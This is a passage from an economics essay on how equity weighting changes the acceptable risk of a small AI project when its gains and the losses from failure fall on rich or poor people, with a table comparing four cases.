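Poor countries would probably have more trouble coping with a pandemic, whether or not AI helped to cause it. Their health systems have also lost money and staff since Covid. Health Policy Watch's *Zero for 52* (2026) reports that international health aid was 30% to 40% lower in 2025 than in 2023. Of 108 low- and lower-middle-income countries assessed, 63% said this had led to job losses, suspended salaries or other cuts among health workers. Countries that can't keep count of deaths may also be slow to notice an outbreak.

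Poor countries did not always do worse during Covid-19, however. Richer countries had more deaths per person at first. According to WHO, life expectancy in many lower-income regions had returned to its pre-pandemic level or risen above it by 2023, while the Americas and many higher-income countries had not fully recovered.

There are reasons to expect the opposite pattern if digital systems fail. People in rich countries rely on computers for wages, food deliveries and hospital records, and they use chatbots far more than people in the poorest countries do. A subsistence farmer who is paid in cash, or not at all, has less to lose if the network goes down.

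This evidence is weaker than the evidence on pandemics. People can use a chatbot without depending on it, and there has been no digital failure on the scale of Covid that would let us measure losses by country. Some poorer countries depend heavily on a few systems, such as mobile money in East Africa. They may also have fewer engineers to repair the damage, and their people may have less money to live on until it is repaired.

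Even a disaster that begins in rich countries could do much of its harm in poor ones. Suppose the rich person's consumption halves, and lost trade and aid reduce each poor person's consumption by 10%. The poor then bear 7% of the dollar loss but 38% of the utility loss.

### The same dollar loss in four cases

The small AI project again adds 0.01 to total consumption every year, but this time failure kills nobody and permanently reduces total consumption by 0.2, or $8,000 a year. The rich person would lose a fifth of their consumption if they bore this loss, while each poor person would lose half of theirs if the poor shared it.

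Let G be the utility that the project adds if it succeeds and L the utility that people lose if it fails. The acceptable risk is

G / (G + L)

| Who gains | Who suffers | Acceptable risk, unweighted | Acceptable risk, using utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich person | The rich person | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| The rich person | The poor | 4.8% | 0.36% |
| The poor | The rich person | 4.8% | 31% |
| The poor | The poor | 4.8% | 3.4% |

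At any given probability of failure, the expected dollar loss is the same in all four cases, but the highest acceptable risk is about 86 times the lowest. For extinction, the highest acceptable risk for the same project was only ten times the lowest, because everyone died regardless of who had gained from it.

When the same people gain and suffer, equity weighting gives results close to the unweighted one, because the same weight applies to their gains and losses. The remaining difference arises mainly because the losses are large. Equity weighting matters most when one group gains and another bears the risk. A planner who also objects to inequality among the survivors, as Fleurbaey does, would be even more cautious in the second row.

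The 31% is somewhat suspect, because at that risk the rich person expects to lose about $2,450 a year so that the poor can expect to gain about $280 in total. Harberger objected to this kind of waste, and giving the poor the money would be far cheaper.

The dollar loss could also consist of deaths. If the analyst values lives by income, a loss of 0.2 equals the deaths of 3.3% of rich people or 13.5% of poor people. There are four poor people for every rich one, so the disaster that kills the poor causes 16 times as many deaths, yet the two disasters are equally bad in the unweighted analysis. If the rich gain and the poor die, the acceptable risk is 0.50% when outcomes are measured in utility.

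More risk would be acceptable if the disaster were temporary. If the poor lost half their consumption for only ten years, the loss would count for 18% as much as a permanent one at a 2% discount rate. The acceptable risk when the rich person gains would then rise from 0.36% to 1.9%, assuming that the failed project never delivered any gain.

Suppose a planner doesn't know which group a catastrophe would hit, and the permanent loss of 0.2 is equally likely to fall on the rich person or the poor one. If the rich person takes the gains, the acceptable risk is 0.66%. This is well below the midpoint of the two figures in the table, which are 0.36% if the loss would certainly fall on the poor person and 4.3% if it would certainly fall on the rich one. Even a planner who thought a digital collapse in rich countries was just as likely as a disaster in poor ones would therefore have to set the limit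 mainly by what the poor stood to lose.
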